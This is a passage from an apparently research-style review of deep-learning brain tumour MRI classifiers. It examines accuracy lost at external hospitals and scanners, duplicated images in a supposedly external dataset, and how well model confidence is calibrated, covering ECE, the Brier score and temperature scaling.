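| Stripped by A | Effect of an unfamiliar skull | Accuracy from the brain and A's outline | Dependence on A's outline |
| Whole head and A, mixed | Accuracy when both versions are familiar | Value of the brain alone when both versions are familiar | Tolerance of a new outline |

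If networks trained on whole heads did badly on stripped images, they might rely on cues outside the brain, or the black edge might disrupt their predictions. The mixed training set helps to distinguish these explanations because it includes images with that edge. If performance on stripped images were still worse after mixed training, this would suggest that stripping had removed either useful information outside the brain or tumour tissue. Training a network only on A's silhouettes would show how well the outline alone predicts the diagnosis.

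The researchers would need to normalise brightness before stripping and keep the brain's size and position the same in every version. Otherwise they would be testing several steps at once, as in the Dhaka comparison. They should also measure how much of each tumour the two programs removed and report sensitivity separately for each class, especially meningiomas. Finally, they should repeat all nine tests on patients from a second hospital, because in the Dhaka comparison the preprocessing that lowered accuracy on familiar sources raised it on a new one.

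## How much accuracy is lost at another hospital or scanner?

Networks that are 94% to 99% accurate on public test images lose from almost nothing to about 18 percentage points on images from another source. Few researchers have measured the loss on patients from a clearly separate hospital, and one dataset published as hospital data turned out to be mostly copies of public images. The loss has several causes, because a new hospital may have different scanners, patients and ways of deciding the diagnosis.

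### How the scanner changes the picture

The brightness of an MRI pixel has no fixed unit. It depends on the tissue, the magnet and the settings that staff choose. In a simple T1-weighted sequence, the signal from a tissue is roughly proportional to

1 − e^(−TR/T1)

TR, the repetition time, is the interval between radio pulses. T1 measures how slowly the tissue recovers its magnetisation after a pulse, so tissues with a short T1 look bright. Gadolinium shortens T1, so a tumour that takes it up stands out. A stronger magnet lengthens T1 in most tissues, so scanners with different magnet strengths produce different images at the same settings.

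The table applies this formula to one imaginary tumour. The assumed T1 of white matter is 600 milliseconds at 1.5 tesla and 850 at 3 tesla, the two common field strengths. The tumour's assumed T1 before contrast is 1,200 milliseconds at 1.5 tesla and 1,500 at 3 tesla, and full uptake of contrast agent adds 2 per second to 1/T1.

| Scan | Signal from white matter | Signal from tumour | Tumour brighter by |
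|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 tesla, TR 500 ms, full uptake | 0.57 | 0.76 | 34% |
| 3 tesla, otherwise the same | 0.44 | 0.74 | 66% |
| 1.5 tesla, TR 700 ms, full uptake | 0.69 | 0.86 | 25% |
| 1.5 tesla, TR 500 ms, half uptake | 0.57 | 0.60 | 6% |

The last row could describe a scan that starts too soon after the injection, since many tumours keep taking up contrast agent for several minutes. Multiplying every pixel by the same number can't undo these differences, because it changes the brightness of the tumour and the white matter by the same factor.

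Other differences affect the texture of the image. A 3 tesla scanner receives a stronger signal, so its images are less grainy, but its radio waves spread less evenly through the head, which leaves some regions darker. Manufacturers use different receiver coils and software to sharpen, smooth and straighten the image. Thick slices blend a small tumour with the tissue above and below it. Some fast three-dimensional sequences also make blood vessels bright, and in a single slice a vessel can then look like a small enhancing tumour.

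### Appearance, patients and labels

A classifier's accuracy may fall at a new hospital for reasons other than the scanner. Researchers distinguish three changes, which often occur together.

| What changes | In terms of probability | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Appearance | How likely an image is, given the diagnosis | The same glioma scanned at 3 tesla instead of 1.5 |
| Patient mix | How common each diagnosis is | Three in four test images show a tumour, but few patients in a clinic have one |
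| Meaning of the labels | Which diagnosis goes with a given image | One hospital labels by pathology report, another by a doctor's reading of the scan |

A different patient mix can make a classifier much less useful even if it recognises each class as well as before. Suppose it detects 98% of tumours and correctly clears 98% of people without one. In a test set where 75% of images show a tumour, 99% of its tumour alarms are right, but in a clinic where 2% of patients have a tumour, only half are. Disease severity can also differ between hospitals. A specialist centre may receive large tumours that a local hospital has already found, while the local hospital sees more small and early ones.

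A change in what the labels mean is harder to fix, because more varied images don't help if the new hospital uses the word "glioma" differently. It can also make a good classifier look bad, because correct predictions count as errors when the new site's labels are wrong.

### Accuracy by source within one benchmark

The Kaggle composite contains images from several sources, so its test folder gives a first indication. Asare broke down the results of his six main networks by the collection each test image matched.

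| Source | Test images | Accuracy of the six networks | Errors by EfficientNetV2-M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Figshare | 305 | 98.4–99.7% | 1 |
| No match found | 636 | 98.3–99.4% | 7 |
| Br35H | 487 | 91.8–92.8% | 38 |
| SARTAJ | 172 | 80.2–85.5% | 25 |

Three more runs with other image sizes or settings widened the SARTAJ range to 77.9–86.6%. Over the whole test folder, the accuracy of the six main networks ranged only from 94.5% to 95.6%. Accuracy therefore depended far more on the source of an image than on the network's architecture, although most papers in this field compare architectures.

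The gap between Figshare and SARTAJ is an unreliable measure of the accuracy lost at a new hospital, because three problems widen or distort it. Nearly all the Figshare test images come from patients who also appear in the training folder, which raises the score for that source. Many of the SARTAJ gliomas probably have wrong labels, which lowers the score there. The mix of diagnoses also differs, since half of the SARTAJ images are meningiomas and hardly any show a healthy brain. The table does show that a developer could move one network's reported accuracy by more than ten points just by changing the proportions of the sources in the test set.

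### The BDNeuro-MRI test

External validation should avoid these problems by testing an unchanged network on patients from elsewhere. For this, Asare used *BDNeuro-MRI* (2026), a dataset of 5,941 contrast-enhanced T1-weighted images in the usual four classes, which its curators say came from Epic & CSCR Hospital in Bangladesh. Before testing, he compared every image with the whole Kaggle composite, using the same hash and pixel comparison as in his audit of the test folder, and found that 4,266 were near-duplicates.

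| Class | Images in BDNeuro-MRI | Copies removed | Images left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glioma | 2,191 | 1,329 (61%) | 862 |
| Meningioma | 1,478 | 1,172 (79%) | 306 |
| Pituitary tumour | 1,485 | 1,200 (81%) | 285 |
| No tumour | 787 | 565 (72%) | 222 |
| Total | 5,941 | 4,266 (72%) | 1,675 |

The curators call the dataset "leakage-free", but the checks they describe cover only overlap between its own training, validation and test folders. *BDNeuro-MRI* (2026), the version they released in September 2026, has the same image counts and description. Many of the composite's tumour images come from the Figshare set, which was collected at two hospitals in China, so a single hospital in Bangladesh can hardly have supplied the whole dataset. The origin of the remaining 1,675 images is uncertain too.

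Asare tested his six networks on those 1,675 images without changing them. The validation column shows their accuracy on the images he had set aside from the training folder.

| Network | Validation | Test folder | External | External, balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/16 | 98.4% | 95.3% | 95.0% | 95.2% |
| ConvNeXt-V2-Tiny | 98.4% | 95.0% | 93.1% | 93.1% |
| EfficientNetV2-M | 99.1% | 95.6% | 93.0% | 93.6% |
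| DINOv2-L | 98.5% | 94.8% | 92.7% | 92.5% |
| Swin-V2-S | 98.6% | 94.5% | 86.0% | 86.1% |
| MedSigLIP-448 | 99.4% | 95.4% | 77.6% | 83.4% |

The networks performed almost identically on the composite's test folder, where none of the 15 pairwise differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. On the external images, 12 of the 15 were significant. MedSigLIP-448 had the best validation score but did worst on the external images. A developer who chose the network by validation score, as is usual, would therefore have lost nearly 18 points.

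The 0.3-point drop in ViT-L/16's accuracy understates the change, because a better result on gliomas offset losses elsewhere. Its sensitivity for gliomas rose from 84.0% in the test folder, where many labels are doubtful, to 94.2% in the external set, but fell from 100% to 96.1% for pituitary tumours and from 99.3% to 92.8% for images without a tumour. The six networks lost between 3.4 and 21.8 points relative to their validation scores. Those scores are somewhat too high as a baseline, because Asare used the validation images to decide which stage of training to keep.

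Most of the mistakes made by MedSigLIP-448 and Swin-V2-S were tumours labelled "no tumour". The published error rates imply about 324 such mistakes out of 375 for MedSigLIP-448 and about 192 out of 234 for Swin-V2-S, but only about 12 out of 84 for ViT-L/16. Source confounding could produce this pattern. Almost all of the composite's healthy brains match Br35H, and very few of its tumours do. A network may therefore partly learn to recognise tumours by the look of the sources their images came from, and then mistake a tumour from another source for a healthy brain.

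MedSigLIP-448 ranked the external images almost as well as those in the test folder, but its answers had shifted towards "no tumour". The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC) measures this ranking. It is the chance that a classifier gives a randomly chosen image of a class a higher probability for that class than it gives a randomly chosen image from outside it. A value of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Averaged over the four classes, MedSigLIP-448's AUC was 0.985 on the test folder and 0.981 on the external images, so a hospital that looked only at the AUC would miss the problem. Because the ranking changed little, adjusting the model's class probabilities using a modest number of local cases might recover much of the loss.

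It is less clear why this network failed and others didn't. Asare suggests that it encoded more information about the source of each image, because a simple classifier using the network's internal numbers could tell Figshare from SARTAJ images with 86.4% accuracy, the highest of the six networks. But ConvNeXt-V2-Tiny came second, at 84.8%, and still classified the external images well. Asare also trained each network only once. A second run of MedSigLIP-448 with a different random starting point might have done much better or worse, so results from these six trained networks aren't enough to rank the architectures.

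Some of the 1,675 external images may also be mirrored copies of training images, which would make the external scores too high. Asare's comparison misses mirror images, which account for many of the repeats within the composite. He repeated the test on a stricter set of 1,485 images, which left out everything with a similar hash but could still include mirrored copies. Accuracy fell by less than one point for each network.

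### Other tests on public data

Other papers use earlier releases of the same dataset. *A Trustworthy Clinical Decision Support Framework for Brain Tumor MRI Classification* (2026) trains and tests a network on version 1, which had 12,064 images, and keeps the curators' own division into training and test folders. This is an internal test, whatever hospital the images came from. The curators later removed exact copies and near-duplicates, which left less than half as many images. Version 1 therefore probably has copies of the same images in both folders, and the paper warns that there was no way to check whether the training and test images came from different patients.

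More often, the "external" set is another Kaggle collection. *NeuroTrustNet* merges three Kaggle collections for training, including the composite and SARTAJ, and reserves a fourth with 4,292 images for testing. It calls this a cross-dataset evaluation and says that the test does not replace clinical validation. Because Kaggle contributors reuse each other's files, even that description needs an image-by-image check for overlap between the training and test sets.

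*Detection and classification of brain tumor using hybrid deep learning models* reports 92.2% accuracy on a Kaggle dataset not used in training. The researchers left out the healthy brains because their network was trained to recognise only the three tumour types. The dataset has 2,870 training images and 394 test images, for a total of 3,264, the same as SARTAJ. If it is SARTAJ, it contains many Figshare slices. Figshare is the usual source for a three-class task, and if the network was trained on it, some of the test images would also have been in the training data. That overlap would raise the network's accuracy, while the doubtful glioma labels would lower it.

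### Tests with a hospital's own scans

Majib and colleagues tested many classifiers on 40 patients from a hospital in Dhaka. Their headline result, 95.2%, is only about four points below the 99.0% that the same classifier reached on public images. But it comes from the classifier that did best at the hospital, and nobody could have known in advance which one that would be.

Results for twelve of the classifiers show what a developer would have got by choosing earlier. All twelve combine features from the same six networks. Each classifier joins the features end to end (concatenation), recalculates each network's weight for every image (attention) or scales each network's contribution (gating).

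| Basis for choosing | Validation | Public test | Dhaka hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best validation score | 99.4% | 99.1% | 88.4% |
| Best score on public test images | 99.2% | 99.3% | 90.5% |
| Best score at the hospital itself | 99.2% | 99.0% | 95.2% |

A realistic estimate of the loss is therefore 9 to 11 points. The four attention classifiers had the lowest validation scores of the twelve, yet three of them did best at the hospital. As with Asare's networks, differences of a few tenths of a point on familiar images did not help in choosing a classifier for unfamiliar ones.

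Part of the accuracy loss in Dhaka may come from the labels. A neurosurgeon at the hospital recommended the slices, reviewed the converted images and assigned the diagnoses, whereas radiologists took the Figshare labels from pathology reports. Any disagreement with the neurosurgeon counted as an error by the classifier, though a tissue sample might have shown that the classifier was right.

The Turkish study described earlier, *A Verifiable Framework for Brain Tumor Classification*, did the reverse, training a Swin-Tiny transformer on the hospital's slices and testing it unchanged on the public BRISC2025 images. Accuracy fell from 97.4% to 94.8%. The hospital data had no patient identifiers, so the researchers had to split it by slice rather than by patient. If that inflated the 97.4% by three to five points, as it did in the Figshare set, the network did about as well on BRISC2025 as it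 would have on new patients from its own hospital.

That would be a remarkably good result, because BRISC2025 includes side and front views and the network had trained only on horizontal slices. Before relying on the figure, readers would want to see the accuracy for each view and a pixel comparison between the two datasets, like the one that exposed the copies in BDNeuro-MRI.

An older result looks similar but is hard to compare. The seven-class network that RSNA described in 2021 scored 93.35% on internal test scans and 91.95% on external ones. The external set contained only high-grade and low-grade gliomas, so the network was not tested on meningiomas, pituitary tumours or healthy brains from another source.

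### A cohort scanned after treatment

All three kinds of change occur together in the study by Christodoulou and colleagues, who predicted two molecular markers of gliomas, IDH mutation and methylation of the MGMT promoter. This methylation is a chemical change that switches off a DNA-repair gene and makes the tumour more sensitive to chemotherapy. They trained their networks on scans taken before surgery at two American centres. Their external cohort, from the University of Missouri, had only scans taken after surgery, and most of its patients had also had radiotherapy and chemotherapy. The surgical cavities, traces of blood and radiation damage on these scans alter the features that the networks use.

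The AUC for IDH mutation fell from 0.94 to 0.77. The cut-off for calling a tumour mutated stayed the same.

| Measure for IDH | Internal test (30 patients) | External test (558 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| AUC (95% interval) | 0.94 (0.84–1.00) | 0.77 (0.71–0.82) |
| Share of tumours with the mutation | 50% | 17% |
| Sensitivity | 80% (12 of 15) | 90% (86 of 96) |
| Specificity | 87% (13 of 15) | 35% (163 of 462) |
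| "Mutated" answers that were right | 86% (12 of 14) | 22% (86 of 385) |

The classifier labelled more than two thirds of the external tumours as mutated, and most of those labels were wrong. A change in patient mix explains part of this. If sensitivity and specificity had stayed at their internal values, about 56% of the "mutated" labels would have been correct at the external mutation rate of 17%. The further fall to 22% came from a large drop in specificity. This split between the two causes is rough because the internal figures come from only 30 patients.

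Christodoulou and colleagues regard 0.77 as a lower bound for scans taken before surgery, because treatment made the task harder and IDH mutations rarely disappear. This is reasonable for the effect of treatment alone, but another hospital could differ in ways that Missouri didn't. Measuring how well the classifier does in its intended use requires a test on untreated patients from elsewhere.

For MGMT, the AUC went from 0.68 to 0.57. The interval for the internal result ran from 0.47 to 0.88, which includes chance (0.5), so the drop shouldn't be attributed to the new hospital. The classifier may have been little better than guessing even on the internal data. Saeed and colleagues, whom the paper cites, tried several architectures on two large datasets and never got an average AUC above 0.63. Treatment can also change the marker, and therefore the label, but the largest study the paper cites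 found such a change in only 7% of 418 pairs of samples.

Similar losses occur where treatment matters less. Christodoulou and colleagues cite an IDH study in which the AUC fell from 0.96 to 0.86 on an outside dataset. They also cite a review of 31 MGMT studies in which the combined figure fell from 0.86 to 0.69 in external validation.

### How often researchers test elsewhere

*Brain Tumor Segmentation and Grading on MRI Using Deep Learning* (Almudaimeegh, Alwashmi and Hamd, 2026) reviewed 117 experimental studies from 2017 to 2026. Only 15 (13%) tested a model on an independent external dataset or across datasets. Of 28 classification studies the review analysed in more detail, 19 reported accuracy above 98% on the Figshare set or a Kaggle collection, but only four did any external validation. None of the 117 studies reported regulatory approval.

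Even 13% may be too high, because it includes tests across public datasets, which can share images. One reviewer made all the decisions, and the search stopped after a set number of results, so a fuller review could find a different percentage. It is unlikely to change the overall finding, though, because half of the 117 studies received the worst rating for external validation.

When studies tested classifiers on data from elsewhere, accuracy usually fell by 2.5 to 15 points. For example, one classifier that scored above 98% on a four-class benchmark scored 93.2% on a separate three-class set. The review also reports that programs for outlining tumours lost 3% to 5% in Dice score on patients from sub-Saharan Africa when their training data came mostly from North America and Europe. These ranges come from studies that ran and published an external test, so the loss could be larger for the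 many models that nobody has tested this way.

### What reduces the loss

The most common proposal, and a sensible one, is to train on more varied data, but public collections offer little variety. Majib and colleagues merged nine of them into 77,719 images, and only 20,794 were left after they removed copies and conflicting labels. Their classifiers still lost about ten points on average at the Dhaka hospital. They didn't train on a single collection for comparison, so the benefit of merging nine is unknown.

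Augmentation adds variety by randomly altering the training images. Almudaimeegh and colleagues found random flips and rotations in 82% of the studies with usable training details, while changes that imitate different scanners were much rarer. Flips and rotations don't address differences in tissue contrast between scanners. Asare trained six networks with the same augmentation, which also varied brightness and contrast by up to 20%. Their external accuracy still ranged from 77.6% to 95.0%, so the augmentation didn't reliably protect against a loss of accuracy.

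Harmonisation is meant to make images from different scanners look alike, for instance by matching their brightness distributions to a common standard. According to Almudaimeegh and colleagues, one group compared five ways of treating brightness, including doing nothing, in programs that outline abnormal tissue. The choice changed Dice scores by about 3% for one network and 6% for another. This shows that brightness treatment matters, but the results don't measure whether it improves tumour classification at a new hospital. Harmonisation can also remove evidence of disease. If one hospital has more patients with large bright tumours, matching its images to another hospital's brightness distribution makes those tumours darker.

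In federated learning, hospitals train a shared model without exchanging scans. Each hospital trains the model on its own patients and shares only the updated weights. Christodoulou and colleagues recommend this method but didn't test it, and the 2026 review lists a federated framework that was later retracted. Federated learning makes it easier to learn from many hospitals, but any gain in accuracy has to come from the variety of their patients and scanners. It also doesn't resolve differences in what a label means.

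Large pretrained models have so far shown no consistent advantage on images from new sources. MedSigLIP-448, which has 429 million weights and learned from medical images paired with text, did worst on Asare's external images. ConvNeXt-V2-Tiny, which has 28 million weights and learned from everyday photographs, scored 15 points higher. The best network, ViT-L/16, is large but also learned from everyday photographs. Medical pretraining might still help other models, since this result comes from one training run of one medically pretrained model.

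Averaging several models with equal weight has better support, and it protects developers who can't tell in advance which network will fail. When Asare averaged the probabilities of his six networks this way, accuracy on the external images was 95.0%, as good as the best single network and 5.4 points above the average of the six. When he set the weights by performance on the validation images, MedSigLIP-448 received 71% of the total weight and accuracy dropped to 78.3%.

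At the Dhaka hospital, the gain from combining models was less consistent. Majib and colleagues averaged three versions of each classifier, trained with different internal functions and random starting points. The table compares this average with the single version that did best in validation. They also tested adding a short numerical summary of the image's brightness and texture to the input.

| Way of combining features | Gain from averaging, with summary | Gain from averaging, without summary | Gain from the summary, averaged versions |
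|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | +2.5 points | +2.1 points | +3.2 points |
| Gating | +2.8 points | +0.1 points | +1.9 points |
| Concatenation | +0.2 points | −0.6 points | −0.4 points |

One point is about seven images here, and all the gains depend on the same 40 patients.

Adjusting a classifier to the new site can help more directly. Asare ran a small test of this with a simple program that combines the six networks' outputs. The program reached 95.8% on the composite's test folder when he fitted it on validation images, and 97.5% when he fitted it on four fifths of the test folder and tested it on the remaining fifth, in rotation. He kept images from the same known patient in the same part, and did the same with detected copies, so these overlaps don't explain the gain. The program had adapted to the folder's mix of sources. It may also have learned to reproduce the doubtful SARTAJ labels,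 which would raise the score without improving any diagnosis. A hospital that wants to adjust a classifier therefore needs its own cases with reliable diagnoses, and further cases set aside to test the result.

All these remedies start from collections of clear examples chosen from a few diagnoses. A more fundamental change is to train on everything a health system scans, including poor images, rare diseases, treated patients and normal scans, as researchers at the University of Michigan did with their model Prima. This approach best addresses the problems of the public datasets because it removes the bias from hand-picked slices and allows healthy and diseased brains to come from the same scanners.

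Even in unselected training scans, the diagnosis is still partly linked to where and how the scan was made. A hospital may, for example, send patients with suspected tumours to its best scanner, or use contrast agent mainly when a doctor already suspects a tumour. Each health system also has its own patients, equipment and reporting habits, so a high score on later scans from the same system would show only that the model can handle ordinary clinical work there. To measure how much accuracy is lost elsewhere, researchers would have to run the unchanged model on every scan from a second health system over a fixed period, and report the results separately for each scanner and diagnosis.

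## Do the stated probabilities match how often the classifier is right?

The stated probabilities match accuracy only roughly, and they can be far off on images from a new source. In the 2026 studies, confidence and accuracy differed on average by 0.3 to 8 percentage points on the collections that supplied the training images, and by up to 21 points on other collections. The lowest of these figures come from test sets that share patients with the training data. Even well-matched probabilities need correcting before use in a clinic where tumours are rarer than in the benchmark.

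### How to measure the match

A classifier is calibrated if its confidence equals its chance of being right. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, define perfect calibration as

P(answer is right | confidence = p) = p, for every p from 0 to 1

Among 100 answers given with 80% confidence, about 80 should be right. Few images get exactly the same confidence, so researchers group answers with similar confidence into bins and compare each bin's accuracy with its mean confidence. A reliability diagram plots accuracy against confidence. Points on the diagonal indicate good calibration, points below it indicate over-confidence, and points above it indicate under-confidence.

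Expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin *b*, and N is the number in all bins. Suppose a network classifies 1,000 test images with these results:

| Mean confidence | Images | Right answers | Accuracy | Gap | Share of images × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 900 | 873 | 97% | 2 points | 1.8 points |
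| 80% | 70 | 49 | 70% | 10 points | 0.7 points |
| 50% | 30 | 18 | 60% | 10 points | 0.3 points |

The ECE is 2.8 points, usually written 0.028. The 30 least certain images hardly affect it. If the network had got all 30 wrong, the gap in that bin would be 50 points, but the ECE would rise only to 0.040. A low ECE is therefore weak evidence of good calibration on difficult cases. Guo and colleagues also describe the maximum calibration error, which is the largest gap in any bin (10 points here).

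The Brier score measures how far all the probabilities are from the truth:

Brier = (1/N) × Σᵢ Σₖ (pᵢₖ − yᵢₖ)²

For image *i*, pᵢₖ is the probability the classifier gives to class *k*, and yᵢₖ is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. The score runs from 0 (perfect) to 2. The image from the softmax example at the start, with 64.4% for glioma and 23.7% for meningioma, scores 0.19 if the tumour is a glioma and 1.01 if it is a meningioma.

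Log-loss, the usual training penalty, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the true class. For the same image, it is 0.44 if the tumour is a glioma and 1.44 if it is a meningioma. Log-loss has no upper limit, so a single mistake made with near certainty can add more to the total than hundreds of good answers combined.

ECE and the Brier score can rank two networks differently. In *Near-duplicate contamination inflates brain MRI benchmark performance*, MedNeXt-B had a lower ECE than ResNet50 (0.032 against 0.044) but a higher Brier score (0.054 against 0.032), because ResNet50 was more accurate. The ECE comparison also depended on the bins. With 15 bins of equal width, the top bin covers every confidence above 93.3% and usually holds most of the answers. When the researchers put equal numbers of answers in each bin, MedNeXt-B still had the lower ECE, but the 95% interval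 for the difference included zero.

### A low ECE does not identify the mistakes

Two classifiers can have the same accuracy and the same ECE even if only one gives confidence scores that help a doctor find its mistakes. For example, two classifiers that only decide whether a tumour is present might each get 950 of 1,000 images right. Classifier A gives every answer a confidence of 95%. Classifier B gives 900 answers a confidence of 99%, and 891 of them are right. It gives the other 100 a confidence of 59%, and 59 of them are right. Both have an ECE of zero. A doctor who checked B's 100 low-confidence answers would find 41 of its 50 mistakes, but A's confidence is the same for every answer, so it can't help the doctor choose which to check. The Brier score does distinguish them, at 0.095 for A and 0.066 for B (lower is better).

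*Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty and Entropy-Thresholded Selective Prediction* describes an early version of its brain tumour network that resembled classifier A. The network had an extra output meant to predict confidence, but within a few rounds of training that output became nearly constant, whether the answer was right or wrong. If the constant had equalled the network's accuracy, the network's ECE would have been close to zero.

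*Evolution of deep learning for structural magnetic resonance imaging analysis*, a 2026 review of Alzheimer's research, draws the same distinction between calibration, which describes probabilities across a population or subgroup, and uncertainty, which concerns an individual prediction.

### How temperature scaling works

Guo and colleagues found that deep networks tended to be over-confident. Once a network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, it can still reduce the log-loss on them by raising its confidence, but its accuracy on new images doesn't rise to match. On most of their datasets, none of which contained brain scans, the ECE was between 4% and 10%.

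The simplest remedy they tested is temperature scaling. A developer trains the network, freezes its weights and runs it on validation images it wasn't trained on. Software then divides the raw scores by a trial number T, the temperature, applies softmax and calculates the average log-loss. It repeats this with other values of T to find the one with the lowest log-loss, then divides the raw scores for every new image by that T.

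The table applies three temperatures to the image from the softmax example, whose raw scores are 2, 1, 0 and −1.

| Temperature | Confidence in "glioma" | Log-loss if it is a glioma | Log-loss if it is a meningioma |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 45.5% | 0.79 | 1.29 |
| 1.0 (no change) | 64.4% | 0.44 | 1.44 |
| 0.6 | 81.2% | 0.21 | 1.87 |

A temperature above 1 lowers confidence, and one below 1 raises it. The ranking of the classes doesn't change, so a single network's answers and accuracy stay the same. In an ensemble, however, scaling each network separately before averaging their probabilities can change the combined answer (*Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification*, 2026).

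The method has only one adjustable number, but it often works very well. Guo and colleagues used it to reduce the ECE from 16.5% to 1.3% for a 110-layer network that sorted photographs into 100 classes. The Pap smear paper cites an earlier study of cervical cells by the same researchers, in which scaling cut the ECE by 85% to 95% but didn't improve how well the networks distinguished the classes. However, the method assumes that the validation images and later images come from the same distribution, which was not true of the Kaggle composite.

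### Why a better ECE came with a worse log-loss

Asare trained his networks with label smoothing, which discourages extreme confidence. In ordinary training, the target probability for the labelled class is 100%. With his smoothing setting of 0.1 and four classes, the target was 92.5% for the labelled class and 2.5% for each of the others. A network that matched these targets would give its chosen class a probability of 92.5% even if it were always right.

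His networks were indeed under-confident on the validation images. The fitted temperatures for all nine runs were between 0.58 and 0.68, so scaling raised their confidence. He then applied the same temperatures to the test folder. The results for his six main networks were:

| Network | Temperature | ECE before | ECE after | Log-loss before | Log-loss after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNetV2-M | 0.58 | 0.040 | 0.037 | 0.228 | 0.262 |
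| ConvNeXt-V2-Tiny | 0.63 | 0.058 | 0.035 | 0.233 | 0.244 |
| Swin-V2-S | 0.62 | 0.053 | 0.040 | 0.253 | 0.277 |
| ViT-L/16 | 0.64 | 0.062 | 0.031 | 0.232 | 0.234 |
| DINOv2-L | 0.59 | 0.054 | 0.043 | 0.245 | 0.276 |
| MedSigLIP-448 | 0.58 | 0.041 | 0.039 | 0.234 | 0.270 |

The ECE fell for eight of the nine runs and rose from 0.035 to 0.040 for the other, an extra run of ConvNeXt-V2-Tiny with different settings. But log-loss rose for all nine, and Brier scores stayed the same or rose slightly.

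Asare's explanation is that temperatures suited to the validation images, where the networks were 98% to 99% accurate, made them too confident on the test images, where they were only about 95% accurate. A simplified example shows how such a temperature can lower ECE while raising log-loss. Suppose a network gives its chosen class a probability of 90% on every image and divides the rest equally among the other three. A temperature of 0.6 raises the 90% to 98.8% and lowers each of the others from 3.3% to 0.4%.

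| Accuracy | ECE before | ECE after | Log-loss before | Log-loss after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98.5%, as in validation | 0.085 | 0.003 | 0.155 | 0.095 |
| 95%, as in the test folder | 0.050 | 0.038 | 0.270 | 0.287 |

At 95% accuracy, the network goes from being 5 points under-confident to 3.8 points over-confident. This lowers ECE because ECE ignores the direction of the error. Log-loss falls by 0.09 for every right answer but rises by 2.10 for every wrong one, so the change lowers the average log-loss only if more than 95.8% of the answers are right. Asare's networks were above 95.8% accuracy in validation and slightly below it on the test folder.

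For a medical classifier, the shift to overconfidence matters more than the slightly smaller gap, because it can discourage a doctor from checking a wrong answer. But some of the increase in log-loss may come from the test folder's doubtful glioma labels, since a confident correct answer is scored as a mistake when the label is wrong.

*Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty and Entropy-Thresholded Selective Prediction* reports better calibration on the same images, with the same amount of label smoothing and almost the same average temperature (0.62). ECE fell from 0.066 to 0.020 for a vision transformer and from 0.072 to 0.016 for ResNet-50. The main difference is probably that its validation and test images came from one pool, so a temperature that suited the validation set also suited the test set. The split kept similar-looking images together but could not do the same for images from the same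 patient, so ECE may be higher on new patients.

In the same paper, Monte Carlo dropout, which averages repeated runs with random parts of the network switched off, gave slightly worse calibration than a single unscaled run. The averaged probabilities had ECEs of 0.070 and 0.074, which contradicts the paper's suggestion that the method restores calibration.

### Familiar patients make calibration look better

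Li and Oluwadare measured how much patient overlap affects the probabilities, using the same pairs of Figshare splits as in their accuracy comparison. They did not apply temperature scaling.

| Network | ECE, patients kept apart | ECE, slices dealt out individually | Brier, patients kept apart | Brier, slices dealt out individually |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 0.0321 | 0.0034 | 0.088 | 0.022 |
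| MobileNetV2 | 0.0383 | 0.0093 | 0.105 | 0.039 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.0320 | 0.0076 | 0.099 | 0.038 |
| DenseNet121 | 0.0228 | 0.0040 | 0.076 | 0.026 |

ResNet50's ECE was more than nine times higher on new patients. The difference was 0.029 (95% interval 0.013 to 0.046), so it is unlikely to result from a few unusual patients.

ResNet50's confidence seems to have stayed high on new patients while its accuracy fell. It classified 98.5% of slices correctly when the same patients could appear in both the training and test sets, and 94.6% when they could not. If it was over-confident in every confidence bin on new patients, its average confidence there was about 97.9%. That is at most one point lower than when patients could appear in both sets, whereas accuracy was almost four points lower.

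This also undermines temperature scaling. If a developer sets aside random slices for validation, confidence and accuracy will already agree on them, and the developer will choose a temperature close to 1. The over-confidence appears only with new patients, so the validation images, like the test images, need to come from different patients than the training images.

### Calibration on images from another source

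Vangala and colleagues found almost no change in average calibration on external images. They fitted temperatures on part of the composite's training folder, then tested nine networks on the composite's test folder and on the 559 SARTAJ images left after they removed detected copies. The average ECE was 0.044 on the test folder and 0.048 on the SARTAJ images.

That average combines large changes in both directions. ECE rose from 0.078 to 0.185 for the small hand-designed network, and by smaller amounts for ResNet-18 and ResNet-50. It fell for the other six networks, from 0.030–0.039 to 0.012–0.022. Without the hand-designed network, the average would have fallen from 0.040 to 0.031.

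Oddly, six networks were better calibrated on the external set than on the test folder, even though their balanced accuracy fell by 1 to 6 points. The test folder may be a poor baseline because of its doubtful glioma labels. The researchers' filtering removed copies of the images with those labels from the external set, but other doubtful labels may remain there. The filter may also have missed mirrored copies and other slices from training patients. The result is therefore weak evidence that calibration would hold at a new hospital.

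Asare's external test was less reassuring. He applied the temperatures from his validation images, unchanged, to the 1,675 BDNeuro-MRI images that remained after he removed copies.

| Network | External accuracy | ECE, composite test folder | ECE, external images |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/16 | 95.0% | 0.031 | 0.031 |
| ConvNeXt-V2-Tiny | 93.1% | 0.035 | 0.047 |
| EfficientNetV2-M | 93.0% | 0.037 | 0.055 |
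| DINOv2-L | 92.7% | 0.043 | 0.056 |
| Swin-V2-S | 86.0% | 0.040 | 0.100 |
| MedSigLIP-448 | 77.6% | 0.039 | 0.205 |

The less accurate a network was on these images, the worse its calibration. MedSigLIP-448 made more than four times as many mistakes as ViT-L/16, but if it was over-confident in every bin, its average confidence was about 98%, roughly the same as ViT-L/16's. In that case, a hospital couldn't have told from the average confidence which of the two was failing. Yet on the composite's test folder, their ECEs were less than 0.01 apart.

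This fits earlier work outside medicine. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) describes a large 2019 comparison in which both accuracy and calibration worsened under dataset shift.

An equal-weight average of Asare's six networks had an expected calibration error of 0.019 on the test folder, lower than any single network's, and 0.043 on the external images, where only ViT-L/16 had a lower error. Averaging lowers the confidence when networks disagree, which probably helps when one of them is confidently wrong.

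### When tumours are rarer than in the training data

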